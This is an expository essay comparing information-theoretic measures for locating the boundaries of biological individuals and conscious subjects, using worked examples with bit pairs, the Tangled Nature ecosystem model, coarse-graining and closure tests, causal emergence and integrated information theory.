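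The boundary may also depend on where the search begins. Suppose one bit is set by a fresh coin toss at every step and a second bit copies it. A search that starts with the copying bit adds the coin bit, because A* rises from 0 to 1 bit and nC falls from 1 bit to 0. A search that starts with the coin bit rejects the copying bit, because nC was already 0. Similarly, a search could group a weathervane with the wind if it started with the weathervane, but not if it started with the wind.

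Sense organs cause a further difficulty. In the earlier example of a memory and a sensor, a search that starts with the memory excludes the sensor because adding it leaves A* at 1 bit and raises nC from 0 to 1. But a sensor's function is to take in new information, and few biologists would exclude an animal's eyes from the individual.

If the candidate includes every measurement, no environment remains, so nC is automatically 0, its lowest possible value. The whole set also always has the highest possible A*.

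### Three corrections for size

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from A* for each microvariable. One can also divide A* by the number of microvariables, or subtract the self-prediction of each part taken separately. The table compares these corrections, using half a bit per microvariable as an illustrative fixed amount.

| Candidate | A* | A* minus cost | A* divided by size | A* minus that of the parts |
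|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying pair, X alone | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Self-copying pair, both bits | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Swapping pair, X alone | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Swapping pair, both bits | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A fixed penalty per microvariable can't distinguish the two pairs, because each has two bits and an A* of 2. If the penalty is below 1 bit, both bits together score highest in either pair, and if it is above 1 bit, no candidate has a positive score. A penalty that grows faster than size can distinguish them. If we subtract 0.4 times the square of the number of bits, a single bit scores highest in the self-copying pair (0.6 against 0.4 for both bits), and both bits together score highest in the swapping pair (0.4 against −0.4 for a single bit). But the same penalty gives the ring of three a score of −0.6, so choosing this penalty sets a maximum size for individuals before anyone looks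 at the data.

Dividing A* by the number of microvariables correctly favours grouping both bits in the swapping pair, but in the self-copying pair it leaves a tie between one bit and both. More generally, a new microvariable raises the average only if it adds more to A* than the existing members' average contribution. This excludes many unrelated variables, but also any real part of an individual that adds less than that average.

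The excess of the whole over the sum of its parts gives the clearest answer, 0 bits for the self-copying pair and 2 bits for the swapping pair. Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, call this excess whole-minus-sum integrated information and note that it can be negative when the parts are highly correlated. For example, if two self-copying bits always start equal, the whole and each part have an A* of 1 bit, so the excess is 1 − 2 = −1 bit. Rajpal and colleagues prefer a revised measure that adds back the smallest amount of information that any part's present state carries about any part's next state. For the two equal bits that amount is 1 bit, which brings the result to 0.

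The excess does not fix a boundary either. Two swapping pairs that never interact have a combined A* of 4 bits, and each bit alone has an A* of 0. The excess for all four bits is therefore 4, twice that of either pair, so two unrelated pairs look like a better individual than one pair. Subtracting the A* of each pair instead of each bit gives 0. To calculate the excess, we would already need to know the right parts, which we are trying to find.

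All three corrections also penalise redundancy. If three bits start equal and take the majority value at every step, then whenever one is flipped, the other two restore it. A single bit has an A* of 1 bit, and so does the trio, since knowing one bit is as good as knowing all three. The trio therefore scores lower than a single bit on every correction: −0.5 against 0.5 with the cost, a third against 1 with division, and −2 against 0 for the excess. This is awkward because Krakauer and colleagues associate biological individuality with robustness and error correction, which often rely on this kind of redundancy.

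Doubrovinski meets a similar problem when tracking patterns in cellular automata. In his framework, a region of the grid can count as a descendant of an earlier one if its contents show how the earlier region was disturbed. A larger region around the descendant usually passes the same test, so he requires descendants to be close to the smallest size that works. But size alone is not enough. Under one rule, which produces four copies of any starting pattern, a region made of half of one copy and half of another is as small as the original and still determines it exactly. He excludes such combinations by also requiring the region to be connected, meaning that it cannot be split into two parts that have no effect on each other within a single step.

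Testing for connectedness distinguishes the two pairs of bits without penalizing size. But the test requires knowing the rule of change, which a survey may not reveal, and it only rules out groups whose parts do not interact directly, so it would not rule out an animal grouped with the grass it eats. The supporting proofs deserve some caution because the paper is a preprint and, according to its declaration, an AI system produced the definitions, the proofs and the text.

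### Half-organisms and new levels

A candidate can be enlarged too little as well as too much. Bourrat points out that neither the original measures nor his causal version, Â, can distinguish a whole individual from part of one, such as a tissue or half an organism. A liver's present state helps to cause its next state, so the liver may score well on its own. Krakauer and colleagues allow individuals to be nested, so they could accept the liver as an individual inside another, but it is harder to accept half an organism as one.

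Bourrat tentatively suggests that, for a given timescale, individuals exist only at the coarsest grain of description at which Â is maximal. If several groupings share the highest score, the rule selects the broadest. This would favour the whole dog over half of it, provided that the whole dog scores at least as well. But the rule can also select too broad a grouping. In the self-copying pair, Â is 1 bit for *X* and 2 bits for the pair, so the rule selects the pair. Dividing each score by the entropy of the system being scored produces a tie, so the rule still selects the pair. Bourrat leaves a more precise rule to future work.

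He has a more detailed proposal for recognising a new level of individual. In an evolutionary transition in individuality, units such as single cells interact and eventually form larger individuals, such as multicellular organisms. One way this might happen is through *ecological scaffolding*, which Black, Bourrat and Rainey described in a model published in 2020. External conditions first hold groups together and make them vary, differ in fitness and pass on their traits. For example, separate puddles might keep groups of cells apart, so that each group grows and founds new ones. At first the groups would disintegrate if the puddles merged, but over time they may evolve ways to stay together without the puddles.

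Let S₁ be the original individual, such as a cell, and S₂ a larger system that includes S₁ and part of its former environment. As the transition proceeds, Bourrat expects S₁ to gain more causal control over its environment and Â to rise for S₂. His first test is whether the larger system now carries information forward at least as well as the smaller one did before the transition:

Â(S₂) / H(Ŝ₂) ≥ Â(S₁) / H(Ŝ₁)

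Dividing by entropy prevents S₂ from scoring higher merely because it has more possible states. It also penalises redundancy less than dividing by the number of microvariables does. If an experimenter sets the majority-rule trio only to the two states in which it normally occurs, all 0 or all 1, its normalised score is 1. The score for setting a single bit is 0, because the other two still form a majority.

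The drawback is that very simple systems can get perfect scores. A single bit that copies itself has a normalised Â of 1, the maximum. Bourrat suggests considering only systems whose entropy exceeds some threshold, which the observer has to choose.

Passing the first test makes S₂ only a potential individual, because the result may still depend on the scaffold. The second test is to set the environment to different states and measure how much Â varies for S₂. Low variance suggests that the groups no longer depend on particular surroundings. In the example, this would mean changing the puddles and checking whether groups of cells still carry information forward.

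The tests cannot replace a search for boundaries. The first requires a smaller system already accepted as "indubitably" an individual, which visitors to an exoplanet would not have. The self-copying pair also passes both tests. If *X* is the accepted individual, the pair matches its normalised score of 1, and no change in the surroundings affects either of them. Low variance can also mislead. The XOR bit has an Â of 1 bit whether the environment is held at 0 or at 1, so the variance is 0, even though changing the environment reverses what the bit passes on.

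Bourrat presents his tests with causal diagrams rather than data. We need a simulated ecosystem to see how self-prediction works when there are many candidates.

### Groups of species in a simulated ecosystem

Rajpal and colleagues applied Krakauer's measures to Tangled Nature, a model in which species evolve together. The model has 1,024 possible species, each defined by a ten-bit string that represents its genome. Each pair of species has a 0.25 probability of affecting each other, and the effects are random numbers between −1 and 1. A species can therefore help another, compete with it or prey on it.

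At each step, the model picks a random organism and kills it with probability 0.2. It then picks another, which may reproduce. Reproduction is more likely when the populations around the organism favour its species and less likely when the whole ecosystem is crowded. Each bit of the offspring's genome can mutate, and any mutation puts the offspring in a different species from its parent. At a mutation rate of 0.01 per bit, about 10% of offspring belong to a different species, and at 0.04 about a third do.

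When mutations are rare, a small set of species coexists for many generations, until a disruptive mutant appears and the ecosystem reorganises around a different set. As the mutation rate rises, the ecosystem spends more of its time reorganising. At a rate of 0.042 it spends about as long reorganising as it does in stable states, and from about 0.05, the *error threshold*, no stable set forms. *Tangled Nature* (2018), an account of the model, attributes this to a species' surroundings changing so fast that a helpful mutation stops being helpful before it can increase the species' population.

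The model is a good place to look for groups because nobody programmed them into it. For each mutation rate, Rajpal and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of 100,000 generations. For groups of 1 to 15 species, they calculated how well a group's current populations predicted its populations one generation later. They report using 10,000 groups of each size in their results, but give a maximum of 100,000 in their methods section. They drew the groups from a list that began with the most populous. They then divided each group's A* by its number of species and averaged the scores for each size.

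At mutation rates up to 0.03, groups of five or six species had the highest average score. The advantage of larger groups was clearest at low rates, where groups of three to nine species scored higher than single species. By 0.03 the differences between sizes were smaller. The best size was three species at 0.04 and one at 0.042 and 0.045. Beyond the error threshold, the scores fell to 0.

Rajpal and colleagues also ran a version in which all species affected each other equally, and found no organisation beyond pairs. This is good evidence that the larger groups in the original model depend on the pattern of interactions and are not simply a product of the scoring method. The groups of six in that model had markedly asymmetric interactions, including predator–prey relationships.

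### What the best group size leaves open

If the same species enter both averages, a higher score per species means that a group's A* exceeds the sum of its members' separate scores. But the averages may not cover the same species. The model has only 1,024 species, so there cannot be 10,000 groups of one, while the 17 most populous species alone can form 12,376 groups of six. The average for single species may therefore include rarer species than the average for groups of six. Rajpal and colleagues ranked the groups by population to make the sizes easier to compare, and the version with equal interactions offers some reassurance, but neither the ranking nor that version rules out this difference.

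Even if the comparison is fair, knowing the best group size does not locate a boundary. An average over groups of six does not show which six species belong together, or whether a few tightly linked groups raised the average. Many of the groups must also overlap. If one contains species 1 to 6 and another contains species 2 to 7, both may score well, and the average does not help choose between them. There are about 1.6 quadrillion possible groups of six, so even a sample of 100,000 would cover only a tiny fraction of them.

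Rajpal and colleagues describe an informational individual as a subsystem that predicts its future better than any of its parts do, and that becomes less predictable if anything is added. Unless A* is divided by group size, no group can meet the second condition, because A* never falls as elements are added. With the division, one could test a particular group by removing each member and adding each outsider in turn, and checking whether the score drops every time. The published averages don't show whether any particular group would pass this test.

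The other measures make the case of single species less clear. Near the error threshold, where single species score best on A*, their nC also peaks, and so does a measure of how strongly each species is integrated with its environment. A species is then both most self-predictive and most dependent on its surroundings. These signs conflict under the original search rule, which is to look for a rise in one and a fall in the other. The nC values may also be too low, because Rajpal and colleagues represent the environment by the total population of all other species. If one predator replaces one competitor, that total stays the same, but the effect on the group may be large.

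Rajpal and colleagues argue that the larger groups imply selection for persistence above the level of the species. Earlier studies of the model fit this interpretation, since they found that its stable periods lengthen over time and that the surviving species become more mutualistic. The scores support only the weaker claim that several populations predict the next generation better together than separately. Showing selection would also require evidence that greater cohesion makes groups last longer.

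The analysis will be difficult to repeat outside a simulation. Krakauer and colleagues suggest applying their measures to the abundance of organisms, the states of cells and the firing rates of neurons, provided that these have been measured consistently over time. Rajpal and colleagues write that real datasets will need further work, including better ways to normalise scores for comparison. They estimated the information at each generation by comparing 10,000 separate histories for each mutation rate, because the populations in Tangled Nature do not settle into a fixed distribution. An ecologist studying a lake has only one history, so she would have to treat different years as repeated samples of the same process. A lake that reorganises as these simulated ecosystems do would violate that assumption.

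## How do the chosen variables and level of detail change the answer?

Before Rajpal and colleagues could score any group in their ecosystem, they had to decide to count species rather than single organisms, and to compare each generation with the next. The visitors to an exoplanet would face similar decisions about their survey. They can simplify what they measure in three ways:

- *Grouping variables* puts some microvariables in the system and the rest in the environment, and keeps every value of each. A system made of the bits *X* and *Y* still has four joint states.
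- *Merging states* treats several states as one. An observer who records only how many of the two bits are 1 can't tell 0, 1 from 1, 0, and sees three states instead of four.
- *Lengthening the time step* means comparing states that are further apart, such as every second one.

Authors use "coarse-graining" for any of these. Bourrat uses it for dividing microvariables into *S* and *E*, while *Dynamical independence* (Barnett and Seth, 2021) uses it mainly for merging states.

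Grouping is also a kind of merging, because someone who watches only *S* can't distinguish states that differ only in *E*. Finding a boundary is therefore a special case of finding which details one can safely ignore.

### When a coarse description predicts itself

Suppose a process has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to any of those three with probability ⅓ each, so it may stay where it is. From state 4, it always stays in state 4. If we merge the first three states into one state, A, and rename the fourth B, then A always leads to A and B to B. Knowing which of the three original states the process is in does not help predict whether it will be in A or B next.

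Mathematicians call a Markov chain *lumpable* with respect to a grouping of its states when this works. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates the textbook condition that, for any two groups, every state in the first must have the same probability of moving into the second. Merging states 1, 2 and 3 meets this condition, but merging 1 with 4 and 2 with 3 does not, because the chain stays in the group of 1 and 4 a third of the time from state 1 and always from state 4.

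We can measure the failure in bits. Let *X* be the detailed state and *Z* the coarse one. The coarse level is informationally closed if

I(Zₜ₊₁; Xₜ | Zₜ) = 0

This is non-closure, nC, with the detailed state replacing the environment. If *Z* records only the state of *S*, and not *E*, the two quantities are equal. In the failed grouping, with all four states equally likely at the start, the current group gives 0.08 bits of information about the next group and the current state gives 0.31 bits, so the detail adds 0.23 bits.

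Merging states can also create memory. In the detailed chain, the next state depends only on the present one. In the failed grouping, an observer who has seen the group of states 1 and 4 once expects it to recur with probability ⅔. After seeing it twice in a row, she should raise that to ⅚, because the process is now more likely to be stuck in state 4.

Pfante, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) compared four ways to define a closed level precisely. One is informational closure. Another, which *Object oriented models vs. data analysis* (2015) calls observational commutativity, requires that merging the states and then watching the coarse process gives the same result as watching the detailed process and then merging. The two conditions differ somewhat in random systems, where information concerns probabilities and an observation is a single outcome.

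Closed levels are rare among arbitrary systems. According to *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains* (2022), the lumpable chains for any given grouping form a null set, so transition probabilities picked at random have zero probability of producing one. But natural systems often have interchangeable parts, and *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* gives a condition under which symmetries make a chain lumpable.

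*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) discusses a classic model of a gas with *n* molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule, chosen at random, moves to the other chamber with probability *q*. If *z* molecules are in the first chamber, that number falls by one with probability qz/n, regardless of which molecules they are. With 40 molecules, there are about 1.1 trillion arrangements but only 41 possible counts, yet the current count predicts the next one as well as the full arrangement does.

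Closure does not guarantee good self-prediction. Merging all the states into one, for example, gives a closed description with no information to predict. Merging also can't add information, because anyone who knows the detailed state can work out the coarse one.

### Slow variables and new levels

That limit seems to contradict a claim by Jessica Flack, one of Krakauer's co-authors. As Krakauer and colleagues restate it, biological systems build *slow variables*, which are coarse-grained summaries of fast, detailed activity. These variables predict a system's local future better than the states of its fluctuating components do.

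The claim makes sense if we compare the summary with what a component can observe at one moment. Suppose an animal repeatedly fights a rival that is equally likely to be weaker or stronger. It wins 70% of its fights if the rival is weaker and 30% if the rival is stronger. The result of the last fight gives it only about 0.02 bits of information about the next. A long record reveals which kind of rival it is and gives about 0.12 bits. An observer who remembered every fight could predict the next one just as well, but the animal needs only its average result.

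Flack also argues that components use these regularities to adjust their own behaviour. When the summaries become better guides than the microscopic details, and the components' separate estimates of them converge, a new level of organisation consolidates. For example, animals in a group that agree on who usually wins might start to behave according to that ranking, which would make it more stable.

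Flack's account gives a reason why a coarse level might arise, which lumpability does not. It also requires more than a slow variable, because the components must estimate that variable and adjust to it. The average temperature of a rock changes slowly and helps predict the rock's future, but the rock's atoms do neither. To test the account, we would need to show that components respond to the slow variable. Flack's claim that reducing uncertainty in this way should be an organising principle of adaptive systems is still a hypothesis.

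### Two newer tests of closure

Barnett and Seth look for coarse variables that behave like a dynamical system in their own right. They call a coarse variable *dynamically independent* if the history of the detailed system adds nothing to predictions of it beyond what its own history provides:

I(Yₜ; past of X | past of Y) = 0

The left-hand side is the *transfer entropy* from the detailed process *X* to the coarse process *Y*. If there is an environment, the transfer entropy is also conditioned on the environment's history. In a galaxy, for example, the average position and total momentum of the stars can be predicted perfectly from their own past values, without any information about individual stars. An arbitrary function of the stars' positions and speeds almost certainly can't be predicted this way.

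Since most complex systems have no perfectly independent coarse variables, Barnett and Seth search for the least dependent ones at each scale. They expect linear models to have perfectly independent variables at every scale if each state depends on only one earlier step, but generally to have none if it depends on two or more. Their search minimises the transfer entropy numerically, as *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) had suggested.

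The amount of dependence stays the same if someone relabels the states or changes the units of measurement, which partly avoids the problem of choosing variables. Any single independent coarse variable can be rewritten as a selection of components from some new list of variables. Those components receive no information from the rest of the list, so they form a system with an nC of 0. But Barnett and Seth warn that two or more such variables will not generally be selections from the same list. The visitors might therefore be unable to find one set of measurements that contains every closed unit as a subset.

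Rosas and colleagues compare closed levels to software. A computer that adds two numbers gets the same result regardless of what its electrons do in detail. They make this precise by grouping histories that lead to the same forecasts:

1. Take the history of the coarse process. Put two histories in the same group if they give the same probabilities for every future of that process.
2. Take the history of the detailed process, and group it in the same way, still forecasting only the coarse process.
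3. If the two sets of groups match one to one, the coarse level is *causally closed*.

The groups are called *causal states*. Rosas and colleagues prove that causal closure in this sense is equivalent to informational closure, so the word "causal" needs some care. They note that the match guarantees the results of interventions only if the detailed description includes everything relevant. Otherwise, it is a best guess from observed correlations, and Bourrat's objection to predictive measures applies.

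A coarse level is called *computationally closed* when its causal states can be formed by merging those of the detailed level. Every informationally closed level formed by merging present states is also computationally closed, but a computationally closed level may still lose distinctions that would improve predictions of its future.

Comparing causal states helps with two problems. First, Rosas and colleagues can set aside trivial cases such as a stream of independent coin tosses, which is informationally closed but has only one causal state, the same as a description that merges everything. Second, the comparison avoids counting one process as two levels when two variables always carry the same information. Both variables may be closed, so an analysis based on closure alone would count them separately. The method also allows for nested levels. Rosas and colleagues give the example of a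 random walk over a network of modules, where the walker's current module predicts its next module, and the size of the current module predicts the size of the next.

A closed level can still be a strange candidate for an individual. Rosas and colleagues describe a ring of cells in which each cell becomes 1 if an odd number of itself and its two neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise. The ring's *parity*, which is whether its number of 1s is odd or even, never changes. If the starting states are random, parity has an A* of 1 bit, the maximum for a single bit. Yet no single cell contains the parity, and flipping any one cell reverses it.

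Closure distinguishes the two pairs of bits without any decision about which bit is the system, but it does not identify *X* and *Y* as the individuals in the self-copying pair. There are 15 ways to merge four joint states, including merging none and merging all. In the self-copying pair, all 15 are closed because no state ever changes. In the swapping pair, only 7 are closed. These include the parity of the two bits, since exchanging them does not affect whether they differ, but not *X* or *Y* alone. Barnett and Seth do not claim that closure identifies individuals. They take the boundary between system and environment as given and refer to Krakauer and colleagues for how to find it.

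### Effective information and causal emergence

The present state of a closed level predicts that level's future as well as the detailed state does. In 2013 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, made the stronger claim that a coarse description can carry more causal information than the detailed one, which they called *causal emergence*.

Their measure, *effective information*, comes from an imagined experiment. Someone sets the process to each of its states equally often and records the state that follows. Effective information is the mutual information between the setting and the result:

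EI = H(next state) − H(next state | set state)

Bourrat's Â, with each setting equally likely, is the same calculation for a candidate system. In the four-state chain it gives:

| Description | Uncertainty about the next state | Uncertainty left once the setting is known | EI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate states | 2 | 1.19 | 0.81 |
| First three states merged | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the detailed description, setting the process to state 1, 2 or 3 leaves log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of uncertainty about the next state, and this happens three times in four. Merging these three states removes that uncertainty. It also halves the initial uncertainty, but this loss is smaller than the gain, so effective information rises by 0.19 bits. As a fraction of the maximum possible for the number of states, it rises from 0.41 to 1.

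Merging states does not always increase effective information. The swapping pair and the self-copying pair each have 2 bits when we keep all four states, and any merging lowers this, since three states can carry at most 1.58 bits. Effective information also does not distinguish the two pairs, since their scores are equal. It compares levels of description for a whole process, and finding a boundary inside the process requires something more. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, makes the related point that the macrostates Hoel and his colleagues identify are random variables, not structures that move through a system.

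(A separate theory by Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2023) is also called causal emergence. It concerns the relationship between the dynamics of a system's parts and its large-scale features.)

Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee objected in 2022 that the uniform distribution of interventions does not come from the system being studied. In the four-state chain, the experimenter sets state 4 a quarter of the time in the detailed experiment, but sets B, which is the same state, half the time in the coarse one. The two descriptions therefore get different scores partly because the scores come from different experiments.

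The difference disappears if the experimenter uses matching weights at both levels. If she sets states 1, 2 and 3 a sixth of the time each and state 4 half the time, the detailed description also gives 1 bit. If she instead keeps the original weights, so that A has three quarters and B one quarter, both descriptions give 0.81 bits. The whole gain in this chain therefore comes from the change of weights. With matching weights, a coarse description can never give more information than the detailed one, for the same reason that merging states can't improve prediction.

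One of Hoel's defences of the measure is that equal weights remove the influence of how often each state happens to occur, and so reveal the mechanism. This is a good reason not to use observed frequencies, but it doesn't settle whether to weight 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally or A and B equally.

In 2017 Hoel compared a system to a communication channel. The amount of information that gets through depends on how often the sender uses each symbol, and the maximum is the channel's capacity. A good code lets the sender reach that capacity, and Hoel proposed that a coarse description works like such a code. The four-state chain has a capacity of 1 bit, and merging the first three states reaches it. But that capacity belongs to the detailed chain, and the experimenter can also reach it by changing her weights without merging anything. The comparison explains why the coarse description is useful and makes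 its higher score less surprising.

In 2022, Hoel and Renzo Comolatti examined more than a dozen other measures of causation and reported cases of causal emergence under all of them. This is good evidence that the effect does not depend on one formula. The result for matching weights still holds for mutual information.

Hoel's revised theory, *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), treats a system's scales as slices of one larger object. It divides causal contributions among the scales, crediting each only with what it adds, and Hoel proposes a measure of how widely the system's causal workings are spread across them. This seems to suit nested individuals better than searching for a single best scale. The theory still requires a detailed description to start from, and because its slices all describe the same whole, it does not determine where one individual ends and another begins.

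### The same dynamics with different individuals

The level of detail can change the answer even in a system with only two bits. Suppose the visitors record the swapping pair only at every second step. The bits swap values and then swap back between recordings, so each appears to keep its value forever. The record is the same as that of the self-copying pair. The search in the previous section put both bits in one individual when the visitors recorded every step, but it finds two individuals when they record every second step.

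A longer step affects larger systems in the same way. The ring of three bits looks like three unrelated self-copying bits if we sample it every third step. In a noisy system, a longer step also reduces every score. If a bit keeps its value nine times in ten at each step, its A* is 0.53 bits over one step, 0.32 over two and less than 0.01 over ten. Krakauer and colleagues expect the regularities they look for to disappear at very long or very short time scales, and call the choice of scale "instrumentally critical".

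The visitors can also change the variables and keep the time step. Let *W* be *X* XOR *Y*, which is 1 when the bits differ. *X* and *W* together determine *Y*, so they describe the same four states as *X* and *Y*. If *X* and *Y* are fair coins, *X* and *W* are also independent. In the self-copying pair, both *X* and *W* keep their values forever. The dynamics still contain two independent lasting bits, but one of them is now a relation between the original two.

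Recoding the swapping pair *X* and *Y* as *X* and *W*, where *W* is *X* XOR *Y*, has a larger effect. *W* never changes, and the next value of *X* is the present value of *Y*, which equals *X* XOR *W*. Krakauer and colleagues' measures gave conflicting results for this same XOR rule.

| What the visitors record | Candidate | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping pair as X and Y | X | 0 | 0 | 1 |
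| Swapping pair as X and Y, every second step | X | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Swapping pair as X and W | X | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Swapping pair as X and W | W | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Self-copying pair as X and Y | X | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Self-copying pair as X and W | W | 1 | 1 | 0 |

*X* has different scores in the first and third rows, although it is the same variable with the same history. The recoding changed only what counts as its environment, and this alone raised A from 0 to 1 bit.

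Krakauer and colleagues accept that researchers can seldom know the right variables and time scale in advance. They expect the search for individuals to favor some choices over others. That may work when one choice scores clearly better, but for the self-copying pair, *X* and *Y*, *X* and *W*, and *Y* and *W* all score equally well.

### Deriving parts in physics

Some physicists have tried to start without even a list of microvariables. In quantum mechanics, a vector in an abstract space represents the state of the whole system, and an operator called the Hamiltonian, which represents energy, determines how the state changes. Neither includes a list of parts. A four-dimensional space can describe two particles with two states each, but there are infinitely many ways to divide it into two such particles. Our recoding of two bits is a small classical example of this freedom.

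In 2014 Max Tegmark asked why observers see the world divided into familiar objects in space when the mathematics allows other divisions. He proved that, under his measure of separability, the description whose parts affect each other least uses states of definite energy, and in that description nothing of interest changes. He therefore considered other principles alongside independence, including integration and the ability to process information over time. Searches for closed levels run a similar risk of selecting variables that never change, because conserved quantities such as parity and total momentum always pass the test for closure.

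In 2020 Sean Carroll and Ashmeet Singh proposed an algorithm for what they called *quantum mereology*, after the branch of philosophy concerned with parts and wholes. The algorithm takes only the Hamiltonian as input and looks for a division into system and environment in which the system behaves almost classically. It penalises rapid growth in the entanglement between system and environment, and the spreading of the system's state away from a definite path. They claim only that it would work in principle, because the number of possible divisions is enormous.

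Both projects replace a list of parts with a decision about what makes a division good. Carroll and Singh want parts that behave like ordinary objects. That is reasonable for explaining why we see a classical world, but less reasonable as a requirement for every individual.

### Are individuals relative to a description?

One response to the recoding problem is that variables we can easily measure and control are natural ones to start from. If *X* and *Y* are switches in different rooms, someone can flip *X* without touching *Y*, but she has to go to both rooms to flip *X* without changing *W*. Rosas and colleagues similarly observe that it is almost impossible to change the momentum of one molecule in a glass of water, but easy to raise the water's temperature. However, which variables are easy to measure and control depends on the instruments, and observers with different senses may find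 other variables easier to measure.

Noise gives two reasons to prefer *X* and *Y* that depend less on human judgment. Suppose each bit in the self-copying pair flips one time in ten, independently of the other. *X* and *Y* each have an A* of 0.53 bits, but *W* has an A* of only 0.32 because it changes whenever exactly one of them flips, which happens 18% of the time. Flips in *W* also tend to coincide with flips in *X*, which violates the assumption in Krakauer and colleagues' model that randomness affects system and environment independently within a step.

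The noise need not favour the original measurements. If the only disturbance flips both bits together, one time in ten, *X* and *Y* still have an A* of 0.53 bits each, but *W* never changes and has an A* of 1 bit. *X* and *W* now have independent randomness, whereas *X* and *Y* do not. In both cases, the way the system changes breaks the tie, regardless of the instruments. The perfectly reliable pair remains ambiguous because it has no disturbance to break the tie.

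Another response is to accept that individuals are relative to a description. Bourrat attributes this view to Krakauer and colleagues and counts it as a strength. On his reading, levels are levels of description, and no single one is *the* level of individuality. Saying that a new level has emerged means that a particular coarse-graining now allows accurate predictions.

Bourrat had developed the idea in a 2023 paper, *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, which treats the individuals that arise in an evolutionary transition as summaries of lower-level evolutionary processes. A biologist can follow every cell in a group or follow the groups as units with their own fitness, and after a transition the group description becomes a good summary of the cell description. Bourrat argues that whether the summary works depends on what the cells do, so using it isn't merely a matter of convenience.

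That seems right, and it limits the sense in which individuals are relative. Anyone can choose a grouping, but the system's dynamics determine whether it is closed. The swapping pair has 7 closed groupings out of 15, whatever names we give its states. No recoding can turn that pair into two bits that evolve independently. Since the swapping pair never sends two states to the same place, each independent bit would have to either keep its value at every step or reverse it at every step. Together they would then change either none of the four joint states or all of them, while the swapping pair changes exactly two. Only a change of time step makes its two bits look independent, and sampling more often would reveal the exchange.

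## How does integrated information theory pick out one conscious system among many candidates?

Krakauer and colleagues allow individuals to be nested, so they can accept a neuron, a brain and a family as individuals at the same time. Nesting is harder to accept for conscious subjects. A brain without one of its neurons is almost as good a candidate as the whole brain, whichever neuron is left out. If each of these sets of neurons had its own experience, every brain would contain billions of subjects. A theory that assigns experiences to physical systems therefore needs a rule for which units belong to one subject.

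Integrated information theory (IIT), which Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, starts from properties that its supporters believe every experience has. The two that matter most for boundaries are that an experience is unitary, meaning it does not reduce to separate experiences, and definite, meaning it has certain contents and no others. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, translate these properties into requirements for a physical system. The resulting rule is roughly that a set of units is a subject if cause and effect bind it together more strongly than any other set that shares units with it.

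### From a candidate to a score

The procedure needs to know how the whole system would respond to interventions, so a survey that only records what happens is not enough. It then works as follows:

1. Choose a candidate set of units in its current state, and hold everything outside it fixed.
2. Set the candidate to each of its possible states equally often, and record what follows. This shows which next state the current state favours most compared with chance, and which previous state best accounts for it.
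3. Cut the candidate into parts by replacing the signals between them with random noise. Try every cut, and find the one that makes the least difference relative to the number of connections it could sever. The difference it makes is the candidate's *system integrated information*, φₛ.
4. Repeat this for every other set of units, at every level of detail.
5. Keep the set with the highest φₛ, discard every set that overlaps it, and search what remains in the same way.

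The last step applies the *exclusion postulate*, and the winning sets are called *complexes*. For the effects of the current state *s*, the difference a cut makes is

φₑ = p(s′ | s) · log₂ [p(s′ | s) / p_cut(s′ | s)]

where s′ is the favoured next state and p_cut is its probability after the cut. There is a similar formula for causes, and the smaller of the two results counts. The unit is the *ibit*, or intrinsic bit. Multiplying by p(s′ | s) penalises uncertainty, so adding an unpredictable unit can lower a candidate's score. Self-prediction, A*, never falls when a candidate grows.

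The starting distribution also doesn't affect IIT's score. A bit that keeps its value but always starts at 0 has an A* of 0, but it gets the same score under IIT as any other self-copying bit because the experimenter tries both values. IIT's score does depend on the current state, so the boundary of a subject can change from one moment to the next.

Some cuts block signals in only one direction. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) explains why, using the example of a part that receives signals from the rest of a system but sends none back. A two-way cut would make a difference, but blocking only the part's outputs makes none, so a candidate that includes the part scores 0. A weathervane therefore never forms a unit with the wind. Eyes that send signals to the brain but receive none would also fall outside the conscious subject. That was awkward when we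 were looking for the boundary of an animal, but it is less so for the boundary of an experience.

Albantakis and colleagues illustrate the search with three noisy units, *A*, *B* and *C*. In the state they examine, φₛ is 0.06 ibits for *A* alone, 0.17 for *A* and *B* together, and 0.13 for all three. *A* and *B* together have the highest value, so they form the complex and *C* is left out.

### Cutting the two pairs of bits

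In the self-copying pair, no signals pass between *X* and *Y*, so cutting them apart changes nothing and the pair has a φₛ of 0. A single bit has no parts to separate, and all of its power over itself counts as integrated. Its current value raises the probability of its next value from ½ to 1, which gives the bit a φₛ of 1 ibit. The theory therefore identifies *X* and *Y* as two separate complexes.

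In the swapping pair, *X* alone scores 0 because, with *Y* fixed, the next value of *X* doesn't depend on its current value. For the whole pair, cutting one connection loses 1 ibit and cutting both loses 2, so the loss per connection is the same. Albantakis and colleagues break such ties by choosing the cut with the larger loss, so the pair has a φₛ of 2 ibits and forms one complex.

These are the intuitive answers, and the minimum cut also handles a case where the excess of the whole over its parts failed. Two swapping pairs that never interact had a higher excess together than either had alone. IIT compares the possible cuts, so nobody has to know the right parts in advance. The cut between the pairs makes no difference, so their combined score is 0.

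The theory still has trouble with redundant systems. When three bits that follow a majority rule are all 0, replacing one bit's signals with noise has no effect on the other two, because their two 0s are still a majority. The trio therefore scores 0, as does every smaller set within it, so according to the theory there is no subject here, even though the trio repairs itself whenever a single bit fails.

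A recent revision changes the scores of both pairs. In *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) consider a bit that copies itself without error. An experimenter can set it to 0 or 1, but a bit left alone at 1 always stays at 1. They conclude that it can't make a difference to itself. Their new measure adds a second requirement, *intrinsic differentiation*, which for a given next state is −log₂ p(s′ | s). This is 0 when the next state is certain, and φₛ can't exceed it.

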